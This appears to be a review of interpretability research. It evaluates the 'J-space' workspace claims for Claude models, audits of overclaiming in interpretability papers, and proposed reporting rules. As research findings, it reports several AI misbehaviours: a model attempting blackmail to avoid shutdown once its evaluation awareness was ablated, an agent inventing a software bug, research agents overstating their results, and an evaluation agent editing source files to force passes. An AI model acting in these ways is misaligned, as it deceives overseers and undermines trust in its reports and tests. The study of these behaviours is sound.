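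A harder test compared two parts of each concept's activation. The researchers recorded the model's activation after the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part and a remainder, rescaled both to the same size and repeated the swaps. The new item entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part, 5% with the remainder and 88% with the J-lens vectors themselves.

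The J-space part accounted for 6 to 7% of the concept's variance, so it had about a quarter of the concept's length, while the remainder had about 97%. Rescaling made the J-space part nearly four times as large, relative to the remainder, as it normally is. The experiment shows that the J-space part has much more effect for its size than the remainder, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes at its usual size.

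The researchers also held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their normal values in every layer while they swapped the remainder. The swap then had no effect, so they concluded that the remainder had worked through the J-space. But in the last few layers, the J-lens vector for a word is almost the same as the direction that sets the word's score. If they fixed the coordinates there too, the word could hardly have become more likely, whether or not the remainder worked through the J-space.

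In another experiment, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought and asked what it noticed. When they added the vector for "lightning" to the user's message, the model reported lightning at the relevant point in its answer but didn't say the word earlier, so the vector doesn't simply force the word out. In Qwen, Nanda found that swaps had a weak positive effect on what the model reports.

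### Can it hold a concept in mind?

*Directed modulation* is the claim that instructions can change what is in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. As the model wrote "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

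The experiment compared instructions to think about a concept, instructions to ignore it, and no instruction. The concept appeared in a substantial share of trials when the model was told to think about it, in fewer when the model was told to ignore it, and almost never without an instruction.

The main rival explanation is that a word in the prompt brings the concept to the top of the lens's ranking regardless of the instruction. The researchers found that mentioning a concept could have almost as strong an effect as asking the model to focus on it. The arithmetic example is better evidence because neither 9 nor 7 appears in "3² − 2".

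The model was also given one passage with two different questions. When it was asked for the next word, it gave an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. When it was asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The question must have made the difference, but it may have brought up grammatical terms in general. To rule this out, one could check whether "noun" and "verb" appear less often than "adjective". Nanda reports moderate success with directed modulation in Qwen, but says he has no good explanation of how it works.

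### Does the model reason with it?

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to infer "spider" without writing it. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

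The vector for "spider" might contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the numbers themselves. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network than the number swap. If the animal vectors had worked only through hidden numbers, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

They then built a probe for each unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that hint at the concept in different ways and ask different things about it. They split the probe in two, as before, and tested 90 prompts:

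| What they swapped | Predicted answer came first (%) |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60 |
| J-space part of the probe | 61 |
| Remainder of the probe | 28 |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates fixed | 6 |

The J-space part contained only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance. Fixing the coordinates is more informative here than in the experiment on reports, because it holds the unspoken concept constant rather than the answer. Most of the remainder's effect seems to pass through the J-space. This is the best-supported claim, although roughly 30 to 40% of swaps still failed.

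Two other examples impressed Nanda. In a rhyming couplet, the lens showed "fight" before the model had written the second line. Swapping it with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the vector affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens in that order. A separate patching experiment, which used average activations instead of J-lens vectors, found effects at the same depths.

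Nanda couldn't reproduce either of these results in Qwen, and suggests that either his team made a mistake or Qwen is less capable. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step. He thinks his questions were too easy. The direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus the one for "capital city", so the model could add the two without first working out the country. He did reproduce the results for multilingual prompts and typing errors. He also counts a task about associations as a success, despite low scores, because his dataset accepted only one answer to each prompt.

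These explanations are plausible. Still, although Nanda says he replicated the core claims, the experiments that most persuaded him that Claude stores intermediate steps in something like a working memory are largely the ones that didn't work in Qwen.

### One vector for many questions

If the J-space makes information available to many processes, one swap there should change the answers to many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts about France's capital, language and continent. When they replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space, the model answered each question as if the prompt had named China.

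They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions, and each question had 12 swaps, for a total of 192 trials. The predicted answer came first in 76 of them, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words.

The results are good evidence that some vectors work for several questions, but "flexible generalisation" suggests something more reliable. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the results with numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, which would limit the claim, or the vectors for number words may not match the model's representation of numbers, which would limit only the method. This experiment can't show which explanation is right.

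Nanda's alternative matters here too, because a vector for "China" that included some of "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia" would change all three answers without being an input to three separate processes. The test with spiders and ants compared the layers where each swap works, and its result is evidence against this alternative in multi-step questions. Repeating that comparison for each of the 16 questions would show whether the same holds here.

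### Which tasks can do without it?

*Selectivity* is the claim that the model needs the J-space for flexible reasoning and reports, but not for routine processing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, then swapped the language's name for another in the J-space throughout the question. The model said "French" when asked which language a Spanish passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages.

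"Spanish" was near the top of the lens about equally often in all four tasks, so this is another case in which finding a concept with the lens doesn't show that the model uses it. The tasks also differ in what the model can draw on. To name the language, it has to produce the word the researchers swapped, or something closely tied to it, but to continue the passage, it can use all the Spanish words there. The swap on the question didn't change those words' activations.

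A second experiment avoids that problem by making the swap at every position. The model read text with lines of a fixed width, and either continued the text, gave the number of characters in a line, or gave the first letter of that number when spelled out. A swap that turned numbers in the forties into numbers in the sixties changed "46" to "65" and "F" to "S". It didn't affect where the model broke lines when it continued the text, although breaking them correctly also depends on line length. The experiment is small, with only 11 passages, but it demonstrates that a model can have the same information in two forms and use them for different tasks.

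Dehaene and Naccache suggested a related test. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was told either to name the implied country or to name a different one. Removing the vector for "France" from early J-space layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when told to, but made it name France about five times as often when told to name a different country. Removing the vector from late layers made "France" less likely under both instructions.

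The broadest test removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers. To avoid blocking the answer itself, Gurnee and colleagues left in place the vectors for the model's ten most likely next words. The strongest version of the test reduced accuracy on multi-step questions from near-perfect to almost zero. Scores for sentiment, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a text barely changed. Translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of the intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model could write out its working, as one would expect if the written working replaced an internal store.

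The researchers also removed random directions, but this is a weak control. Ten random directions contain far less of an activation than the ten most active J-lens vectors, so removing the random ones should do less damage even if the J-space isn't special. The undamaged tasks are a better control because they were tested under the same ablation as the damaged ones. However, many of the undamaged tasks only require the model to choose from a few options, while most of the damaged ones require it to produce an answer from scratch, so the difficulty of the output could explain part of the difference.

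The word "automatic" is also a problem. Gurnee and colleagues list one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need the J-space, yet the ablation hurt performance on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. They suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a model if it doesn't need the J-space. With that definition, "automatic tasks don't need the J-space" is true whatever the experiments find. To test the claim, someone would have to classify the tasks first, and Gurnee and colleagues say they can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space.

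### Where it is

The report places the workspace in the layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Its most striking evidence comes from comparing J-lens vectors between layers. If "dog" is close to "cat" and far from "tax" at two layers, the vectors at those layers have a similar arrangement. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar the arrangements are across the whole vocabulary. In Sonnet 4.5, CKA showed three blocks of similar layers, which the report calls sensory, workspace and motor.

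Other measurements change at similar depths. Before the middle block, the readouts look like noise. Within the block, the same word tends to stay at the top across neighbouring tokens, and after it the lens mostly shows the next word. But all these measurements use the J-lens, which may work badly in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the late boundary as "somewhat post-hoc". They also note that some models change more gradually, and that looking at only 25 layers makes the blocks seem sharper.

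In one experiment that doesn't depend on the lens, the researchers replaced a country's name with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries, in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38 on their scale of 0 to 100, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Something changes at that depth, but a network could settle on one reading of an ambiguous word without having a workspace.

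The evidence for three blocks is weaker in other models. Nanda found similar but less distinct blocks in Qwen, and thought the middle one looked like two or three overlapping bands. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, the consciousness researcher Erik Hoel cites an outside analysis of several open models, which seems to use Anthropic's code and shows no sharp division into three. Hoel warns that it isn't an exact replication and that he doesn't want to rely on it too heavily. Even so, it is a reason to treat the three-block structure as a finding about Sonnet 4.5 rather than about "language models", the term in the paper's title. The functional claims could still hold in a model with gradual boundaries between blocks.

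### How much it holds

Gurnee and colleagues measured capacity by adding J-lens vectors to a reconstruction of each activation until the next vector helped no more than a random direction would. They typically stopped at about 25 vectors. Together, these vectors explained less than 10% of the activation's variance beyond what a random set explained.

Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas, because several words can belong to the same idea. In a better test, the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words it had read appeared in the lens at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few words, including animals the model hadn't reached yet. The model seems to have represented the category, which the lens showed as many separate words. When the category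 changed, the old words disappeared quickly.

These results support a limit on how many unrelated words the lens shows at once. Butlin and colleagues point out that the model may also be holding concepts that have no token, so its capacity may be larger than the lens suggests. The variance figure has the same weakness. It shows that J-lens vectors make up a small part of the activations, but it doesn't show that everything the model can reason with makes up a small part.

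### How widely it connects

For the third structural claim, the researchers measured how strongly each MLP layer responds to different directions. In the middle layers, MLPs amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions, but they amplified the output directions of individual neurons barely more than random ones.

They also looked for attention heads that copy J-lens vectors accurately from one token to another, and compared the top 1% with the top 1% for other sets of directions. One set was the J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which keeps the angles between them but changes where they point. The heads for the real vectors scored clearly higher. Removing these heads reduced the rate at which the model reported an implanted thought from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. Removing these heads changed the most likely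 next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads, so general damage is unlikely to explain the drop.

This is good evidence that a few heads carry J-space information between tokens. The result for MLPs is less surprising, because Gurnee and colleagues chose J-lens vectors for their average effect on later outputs, and a direction that later layers amplify tends to have a large effect. Butlin and colleagues make a similar point about broadcasting in general. They add that the scores for heads are averages, so each head may carry only a fragment of the J-space.

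### A test that the model sees through

The report also proposes using the lens to find hidden reasoning in safety tests. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. The lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The intact model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed vectors for words such as "fake", "test" and "scenario", the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. It said the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%.

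Gurnee and colleagues conclude that awareness of the test was one cause of the good behaviour. Nanda is less sure, because the ablation may only have stopped the model from writing words like "test". What a model writes early in its reasoning affects what it does later, so banning those words from its output might have had a similar effect. Testing such a ban would be a useful control, as would removing equally active vectors for unrelated words. Nanda expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

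### Is it a global workspace?

Even if all eight claims were true, they wouldn't show that the model has a global workspace as neuroscientists describe it. Butlin and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. A model could have some representations that it can report and reason with. Those representations could also form a single stream, with shared rules for what enters it and what effects it has. The stream could further connect specialised modules and send the same information to all of them, as the theory says the brain's workspace does. They find strong evidence for the representations and inconclusive evidence for a single stream. Gurnee and colleagues themselves say they haven't shown that the model has separate modules or found what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

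Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic. They see close parallels in reportability, selectivity, limited capacity and broad connections, and call the finding a landmark. But they also list differences. One is that information enters the brain's workspace in an all-or-none way, which they call *ignition*, and they write that this "remains to be fully demonstrated" in the model. Gurnee and colleagues added the experiment with mixed countries after the first draft of the commentary, and it gives some evidence of ignition. So does a finding that the model does somewhat worse at arithmetic while keeping another concept active. A more direct test would be to show a model images of increasing contrast and check whether the J-space switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually.

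Dehaene and Naccache also say that the model largely lacks recurrence. Brain circuits can keep information active by passing it around in loops, but a transformer processes each token in one pass from the first layer to the last. They mention two partial substitutes: the layers perform successive steps, and the model takes its own output as input when it generates the next token.

Hoel objects to the method, arguing that Gurnee and colleagues reduced "global workspace" to reportability, picked out the representations most closely connected to reports, and then found that they have the properties that accompany reportability. He thinks this makes the theory trivial and impossible to falsify. He points out that the logit lens, which measures even more directly what a model is about to say, shows much of the same structure.

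This is a fair criticism of the first experiments on report and of some of the evidence about connections. It is less convincing for reasoning and selectivity. The J-lens formula does not ensure that swapping "spider" with "ant" will change a number, or that a model will keep writing Spanish after a swap that makes it call the language French. The comparison with the logit lens is also less damaging than it seems, because swaps along logit lens vectors changed the answer substantially less often than J-lens swaps did. Butlin and colleagues also say the central finding is neither trivial nor predictable.

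Hoel has a stronger case about the name. Nanda describes the J-space in terms close to "working memory for intermediate steps", and that description is enough to explain most of the functional results without ignition, modules or a comparison with the brain. Nanda declines to judge whether the J-space is like a global workspace, and calls that claim the least interesting one.

The workspace account led to one unusual prediction. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, teaching it what to say when someone interrupts it should also change how it behaves when uninterrupted. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when asked to pause in the middle of a task. They then tested it without such requests, on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07.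 Removing J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the untrained model. On a second benchmark, the same kind of ablation reversed only part of the improvement. Nanda likes the experiment, but thinks other theories of how language models work could also have suggested it.

| Claim | Main evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The J-space part of a concept changed reports in 59% of trials, the remainder in 5% | Supported, but partly built into the method. Weak effect in Qwen |
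| Directed modulation | Instructed concepts appear in the lens, and almost never do without an instruction | Supported, though mentioning a word has a similar effect. Moderate success in Qwen |
| Internal reasoning | Swapping an unspoken step changed the answer in 54 to 70% of cases | Strong in Claude. Mixed in Qwen, where poems and arithmetic failed |
| Flexible generalisation | One swap gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials | Holds for some concepts, especially countries, but not reliably |
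| Selectivity | Swaps changed answers about language and line length, but not the continuation of the text | Good evidence in small experiments. "Automatic" needs an independent definition |
| Band of layers | Three blocks in Sonnet 4.5, and a sudden choice between mixed countries | Plausible for Sonnet 4.5. Less clear in other models |
| Limited capacity | About 25 active vectors, and about six unrelated words from a list | Shown for what the lens can name |
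| Broad connections | MLPs amplify the vectors about tenfold, and a few heads relay them | Good for the heads. The MLP result is partly built into the method |
| Global workspace | The eight results above, taken together | A useful analogy. Modules, a single stream and full ignition remain unproven |

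## How often do claims exceed the evidence, and what rules are proposed?

The evidence for the workspace report's claims is uneven. To find out how common this is, researchers have audited collections of interpretability papers by comparing the wording of each claim with the experiment behind it. They found strong wording in many papers, but their percentages are less precise than they look.

### The wording of 186 claims

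Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. In a pilot study, they gave each claim two ratings from 1 to 3, based on the rungs of Pearl's ladder. One rating was for the method and the other for the wording. A probe rates 1 and activation patching rates 2. Among words, "predicts" rates 1, "mediates" rates 2 and "encodes" rates 3. They then calculated

gap = max(0, wording rating − method rating)

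If a paper uses a probe and concludes that the model "encodes" a property, the gap is 2. If it patches some attention heads and calls them "the circuit", the gap is 1.

Of the 185 claims with both ratings, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of 1 and 23 had a gap of 2. The wording therefore went beyond the method in 53.5% of claims (95% interval 44 to 63%). The average rate was 64% for the 16 papers that searched for circuits and 35% for the seven applied papers, though both groups are small.

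Some of these gaps may only reflect convention, since "the circuit" can mean the circuit that the paper found. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gap came only from such conventions, the overall rate fell to 47.0%.

Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main ratings with human oversight, and a check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then rated all the claims again from identical instructions. Their rates of overclaiming ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5's rate was 41.9%, almost 12 points lower than in its main ratings. The interval of 44 to 63% accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of rater, so the true uncertainty is larger.

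The models agreed less about wording than about methods. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.56 for wording and 0.66 for methods. Joshi and colleagues had decided beforehand that 0.6 would count as substantial agreement.

The rating scheme is also inconsistent with the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors. The checklist classifies "encodes" as a claim of association, so an author could follow it and still get a gap of 2 under the rating scheme. Interchange interventions also count as interventional evidence in the rating scheme but as counterfactual evidence in the checklist.

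Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their rate as evidence that interpretability findings are unreliable. The rate measures how often a reader could take a claim to mean more than the experiment showed. One paper they used to calibrate the ratings describes "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, a stronger claim than its method supports, yet several groups have replicated its findings. Joshi and colleagues cite a study of probes in production systems as an example of good wording. It says that probes "may be promising", reports how well they worked and where they failed, and makes no claim about what the model computes.

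### Unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu checked whether papers that make causal claims state their identification assumptions or instead report a good score, such as high faithfulness, as if it established the cause.

One coder examined ten papers that Lin and Liu had chosen by hand. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions elsewhere. Eight relied fully or partly on a score in place of assumptions. The other two were about how such scores can mislead.

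Two other coders then rated 30 papers, and Lin and Liu report that none of these had a section on assumptions either. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the main text has such a section. The evidence that these sections are missing therefore comes from the ten papers, and their absence there isn't surprising because the field has no custom of writing them.

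The coders of the larger sample often disagreed. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of assumptions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions in 57% of cases, compared with about 42% expected by chance (κ = 0.26). Lin and Liu argue that this low agreement strengthens their case, because it shows that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. The low agreement could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear, or that abstracts contain too little information to judge.

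Lin and Liu also describe some of the papers inaccurately:

- They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads for indirect object identification, but the circuit has 26. They also record no test that could have refuted the circuit, although Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would violate their own completeness criterion, and reported finding some.
- They write that Huang and colleagues ablated single neurons and assumed that these were the right causal units. Huang and colleagues in fact inserted activations from other prompts to test whether single neurons had the effects their labels suggest, and found no evidence that they did.
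- They write that Makelov and colleagues assumed that the subspace they patched was the only cause of the effect. That paper's main result is that this assumption can fail.

These errors make the field look less self-critical than it is, but they don't affect the narrower finding that none of the ten papers sets out its assumptions in one place.

### Running the code

In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues checked research by running its code, since an audit of wording can't detect a wrong number. They built MechEvalAgent, a system based on the coding agent Claude Code, and applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research: ten attempts by AI agents to replicate published work, ten studies of open questions by AI agents, and ten code repositories by human researchers.

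The system answers 23 yes-or-no questions. Some concern coherence, such as whether the conclusions follow from the results. Others concern reproducibility, such as whether the code runs and gives the reported numbers. The last three are about whether the findings carry over to new models, data or methods.

At least one reproducibility check failed in 93.3% of the projects, and at least one coherence check failed in 80%. These figures overstate the problem, partly because a single failed check is enough for a project to count. If each of the 11 reproducibility checks independently had a 10% chance of failing, a project would still have a 69% chance of failing at least one. Bai and colleagues also ran every evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run. On average, 60% of the checks on code quality failed, often because of errors that the research agent fixed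 a few steps later. Only 13.3% of the checks on replicating the results failed.

One AI agent wrote that its results "strongly supported" a circuit for indirect object identification, although the circuit gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit (its logit difference was −4.2% of the model's). Another agent claimed to have found a circuit for unanswerable questions, but removing it did less damage than removing random components (0.73 times as much). A third reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it came from the first 20 examples; on the full dataset, the correlation was 0.72. One human-written repository had no code for two of the analyses in its paper.

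Human experts who used the same checklists agreed with the system more than 80% of the time. The system found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, and 51 that they missed. When it could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average. But the experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them checked each project, so we can't tell from the study how often two experts would agree. In early runs, the system also sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, until Bai and colleagues restricted its access.

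Running the code is a good way to find wrong numbers and missing experiments, but it doesn't test every claim drawn from a result. A probe's 95% accuracy can be reproducible even if the model never uses the information the probe detects.

### Do automated explanations match published ones?

AI systems can now design interpretability experiments and write explanations of the results. Researchers often evaluate these systems by checking whether they rediscover published findings. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that this is a weak test.

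A system based on Claude Opus 4.1 received the components of six published circuits, ran experiments on each component and described its role. GPT-5 then matched these descriptions with the published ones. The system did fairly well, but so did a simpler version that worked from a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments. The score therefore didn't reward the system for testing its hypotheses.

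A published explanation can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous token" head. On 150 ordinary texts, the head gave the most attention to the previous token only 42% of the time. A system that rejected the label would lose points, even though its answer may be better.

The system may also have memorized the published answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about indirect object identification without running any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. To test whether it relied on memory, they mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memorization can't fully explain its performance. Below that level, accuracy barely changed, either because the system had memorized the answer or because the pattern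 was still detectable despite the noise.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They measured the change for every pair of heads and treated it as a distance. The *silhouette score* of a head is then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the head clearly belongs in its group, and a negative score means that it is closer to another one.

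The published groups had average scores between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, while random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groups are therefore better than chance, but not cleanly separated. The test also doesn't show whether a group has the right name, because all three name movers could be interchangeable even if "name mover" were a poor description of them.

### What authors would have to report

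Lin and Liu propose a rule borrowed from economics, where researchers who estimate the effect of a policy are expected to state the assumptions behind the estimate. In interpretability, an author would:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is violated, or state what result would count against it.
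5. Discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the main assumptions failed.

Joshi and colleagues' checklist is shorter. Authors state what they measured, which rung their evidence reaches and which rung their claim needs. If the claim needs a higher rung than the evidence reaches, they must run a stronger experiment or weaken the wording. They also list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, the settings they varied, and the models and tasks to which the claim applies.

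Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about circuits, divides the evidence into five types:

| Type of validity | What a researcher has to show |
|---|---|
| Construct | The claimed function is specific enough to test and could turn out to be absent |
| Internal | The components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour |
| External | The effect holds at other intervention strengths, on other prompts and in other models |
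| Measurement | The score is reliable and higher than a suitable baseline |
| Interpretive | The description fits the evidence, and rival explanations don't fit as well |

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* treats a claim as only as strong as its weakest type of evidence, much as a bundle of claims is never more probable than its least probable claim. It gives verdicts in tiers instead of numbers because a score such as 0.73 would suggest more precision than the evidence allows.

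Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* puts construct validity first among the types, because researchers have to define a function independently of the components they find. If they define politeness heads as whatever heads their search returns, no later experiment can show that the search was wrong.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* applies the framework to 13 published claims. Only two are in the top tier, and both concern toy models. One is an account of how a small transformer learned modular addition. The other is superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. Induction heads are one tier lower. Seven claims, including those about indirect object identification, ROME and Othello-GPT, are "causally suggestive". The other three are only "proposed". The two best-supported claims qualify only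 within their narrow scope, so authors can sometimes improve a verdict by claiming less. These are the project's own judgements, and other reviewers might place some claims differently.

### Thresholds and continuing review

Researchers can also set a numerical standard before the analysis, so that they can't lower it afterwards. McCann (2026) did this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* for an explanation of a small transformer that tracks brackets. The explanation had to match the network's outputs and weights closely. It also had to predict the effects of patching and of ablating each component, each with a correlation above 0.99.

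Three of these four tests were uninformative for the network that McCann explained, because the explanation could not fail them. McCann built the explanation from the network's own weights, so the weights had to match. The planned method for predicting patching effects gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five networks, far below the threshold. McCann then switched to a method whose predictions must equal the measured effects, apart from small numerical errors, so the explanation passed both the patching and ablation tests automatically. It failed the fourth test, which compared outputs, with a difference 1.74 times the permitted limit.

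McCann discloses all this and treats comparisons between separately trained networks as the real test, where the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. This case shows that setting a threshold in advance is of little use if the researcher can still change the calculation, or if a wrong explanation would also pass. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a stricter rule, under which researchers register a prediction before anyone generates the test data, then test it on models they did not use to develop it.

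Lan and colleagues want reviewing to continue after publication. They propose a shared platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and debate guidelines for good practice. The platform would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. If a later study refuted one of those assumptions, the platform would warn people following the claim. For example, after Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can work through a dormant pathway, the platform could have flagged earlier claims that assumed otherwise.

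Such a platform would need many active users, and Lan and colleagues haven't recruited them yet. Checking other people's work also does little for a researcher's career, so they suggest public profiles that would give researchers credit for reviews, replications and small corrections.

The proposals address different faults, so they could work together:

| Fault in a report | Proposal that addresses it most directly |
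|---|---|
| A probe result appears as a claim about what the model uses | Joshi and colleagues' checklist |
| A patch might work through a dormant pathway, and the report doesn't mention this | Lin and Liu's list of assumptions |
| Strong evidence for one claim hides the lack of evidence for another | Mechanistic Validity's weakest-type rule |
| The researchers chose the passing score after seeing the results | A threshold and calculation fixed in advance |
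| The code doesn't produce the reported number | An evaluation that runs the code |
| A later study refutes an assumption | Lan and colleagues' platform |

### Cost and exploratory research

Some of the work these rules require takes little time or money, although one objection is that they would take too much of both. Running the models that coded the claims in Joshi and colleagues' study cost about $139 in total. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes to check an AI agent's project and around an hour for a human-written repository, while human experts needed an average of 2.2 hours per project. Under Lin and Liu's rule, an author who lacks the time or money to test an assumption can instead write a sentence about what would refute it.

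The controls take more work. Repeating an intervention at every layer, or in a second model, can multiply the work a study requires, and automated reviewing doesn't reduce this. But authors only need these experiments for the claims they want to make, so a paper that makes no claim about other models doesn't have to test them.

Authors could also fill in the forms without thinking. Lin and Liu accept this risk and want reviewers to tell real assumptions from standard phrases. For example, "We assume that patching isolates the mechanism" would satisfy the rule, but a reader learns nothing from it. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

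Rules could also discourage exploratory research, especially in a young field whose methods are still changing. All three groups try to limit this risk. Lin and Liu's rule applies only to papers that use causal language. Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines that researchers can revise or remove. Joshi and colleagues say their checklist shouldn't become a barrier to publication.

These replies are mostly convincing, because an exploratory study can report "a candidate direction" without losing any of its results. However, a careful abstract may look less impressive than a bold one, so a voluntary checklist could disadvantage authors who use it. Lin and Liu want conferences such as NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML to add their rule to the checklists authors already complete, which would reduce this problem.

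### Is usefulness a better test?

The pragmatic view challenges the purpose of these rules. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge interpretability by its results on tasks where success would bring the field closer to an ultimate goal, such as detecting deception.

This view has the advantage that success on a task is easier to check than a claim about what a feature "really" represents. It also avoids rewarding researchers for scores that random networks can also achieve, and it may encourage modest wording. The applied papers in the pilot had the lowest rate of overstated claims, although seven papers are too few to be confident.

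Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is useful evidence about another only if the method relies on something both tasks share. They cite cases where probes on sparse autoencoder features failed when the data changed. If researchers don't know why a probe worked, they can't predict when it will stop working.

That reply is strongest where nobody can test the method under the conditions in which it will be used. A company that wants to detect child users can collect new conversations every month and measure the detector's accuracy, so it doesn't need to know the mechanism. Someone who wants to detect deception by a future model has no such data, so they have to argue that the detector should still work, and for that they need to know what it responds to.

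Lan and colleagues add that usefulness needs a definition. Whether a vector "steers well" depends on the benchmark, which can leave out cases that matter in practice. The pragmatic view therefore changes which claims researchers make, but those claims still need tests and controls. It also doesn't justify inferring a mechanism from the usefulness of a tool such as ROME.

### A completed claim table

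In this invented report, researchers test the statement "Layer 12 holds a direction for whether the user is a child, and the model uses it to soften its answers." Without intervention, the model gives soft answers to 80% of children's questions and 50% of adults' questions. In a *swap*, the researchers take a child's conversation and set the activation along the direction to its average value in adults' conversations.

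| Claim | Test | Control | Result | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Linear probe on new conversations in which adults and children write in the same style | Word counts, and a probe trained on shuffled labels | 85% accuracy, against 55% for word counts and 50% for shuffled labels | "A linear probe can identify child users from layer 12" |
| Used | Swap at layer 12 | Equally large changes along 100 unrelated directions | Soft answers to children fall from 80% to 62%. With unrelated directions, they never fall below 76% | "Changing the direction makes answers to children less soft" |
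| Located here | The same swap at every layer | Comparison between layers | A fall of 16 to 19 points at layers 10 to 15, and less than 3 points elsewhere | "The swap works at layers 10 to 15" |
| Correctly named | Probe on parents who ask about homework | Adults who ask about other subjects | The probe labels 48% of the parents "child", against 14% of the other adults | "The direction responds to child users and to talk of homework" |
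| Complete | Difference between children and adults that remains after the swap | Swap of the whole activation | 12 of the 30 points remain, against 1 point after swapping the whole activation | "The swap removes 60% of the difference" |
| Unique | Search for a second direction at right angles to the first | The same search with shuffled labels | Swapping the second direction lowers soft answers by 15 points, against 1 point for the control | "At least two directions have this effect" |
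| General | Swap on new topics, in French and in a second model | Unrelated directions on the same prompts | A fall of 17 points on new topics. No clear effect in French. The second model is untested | "The effect holds for new topics in English in this model" |

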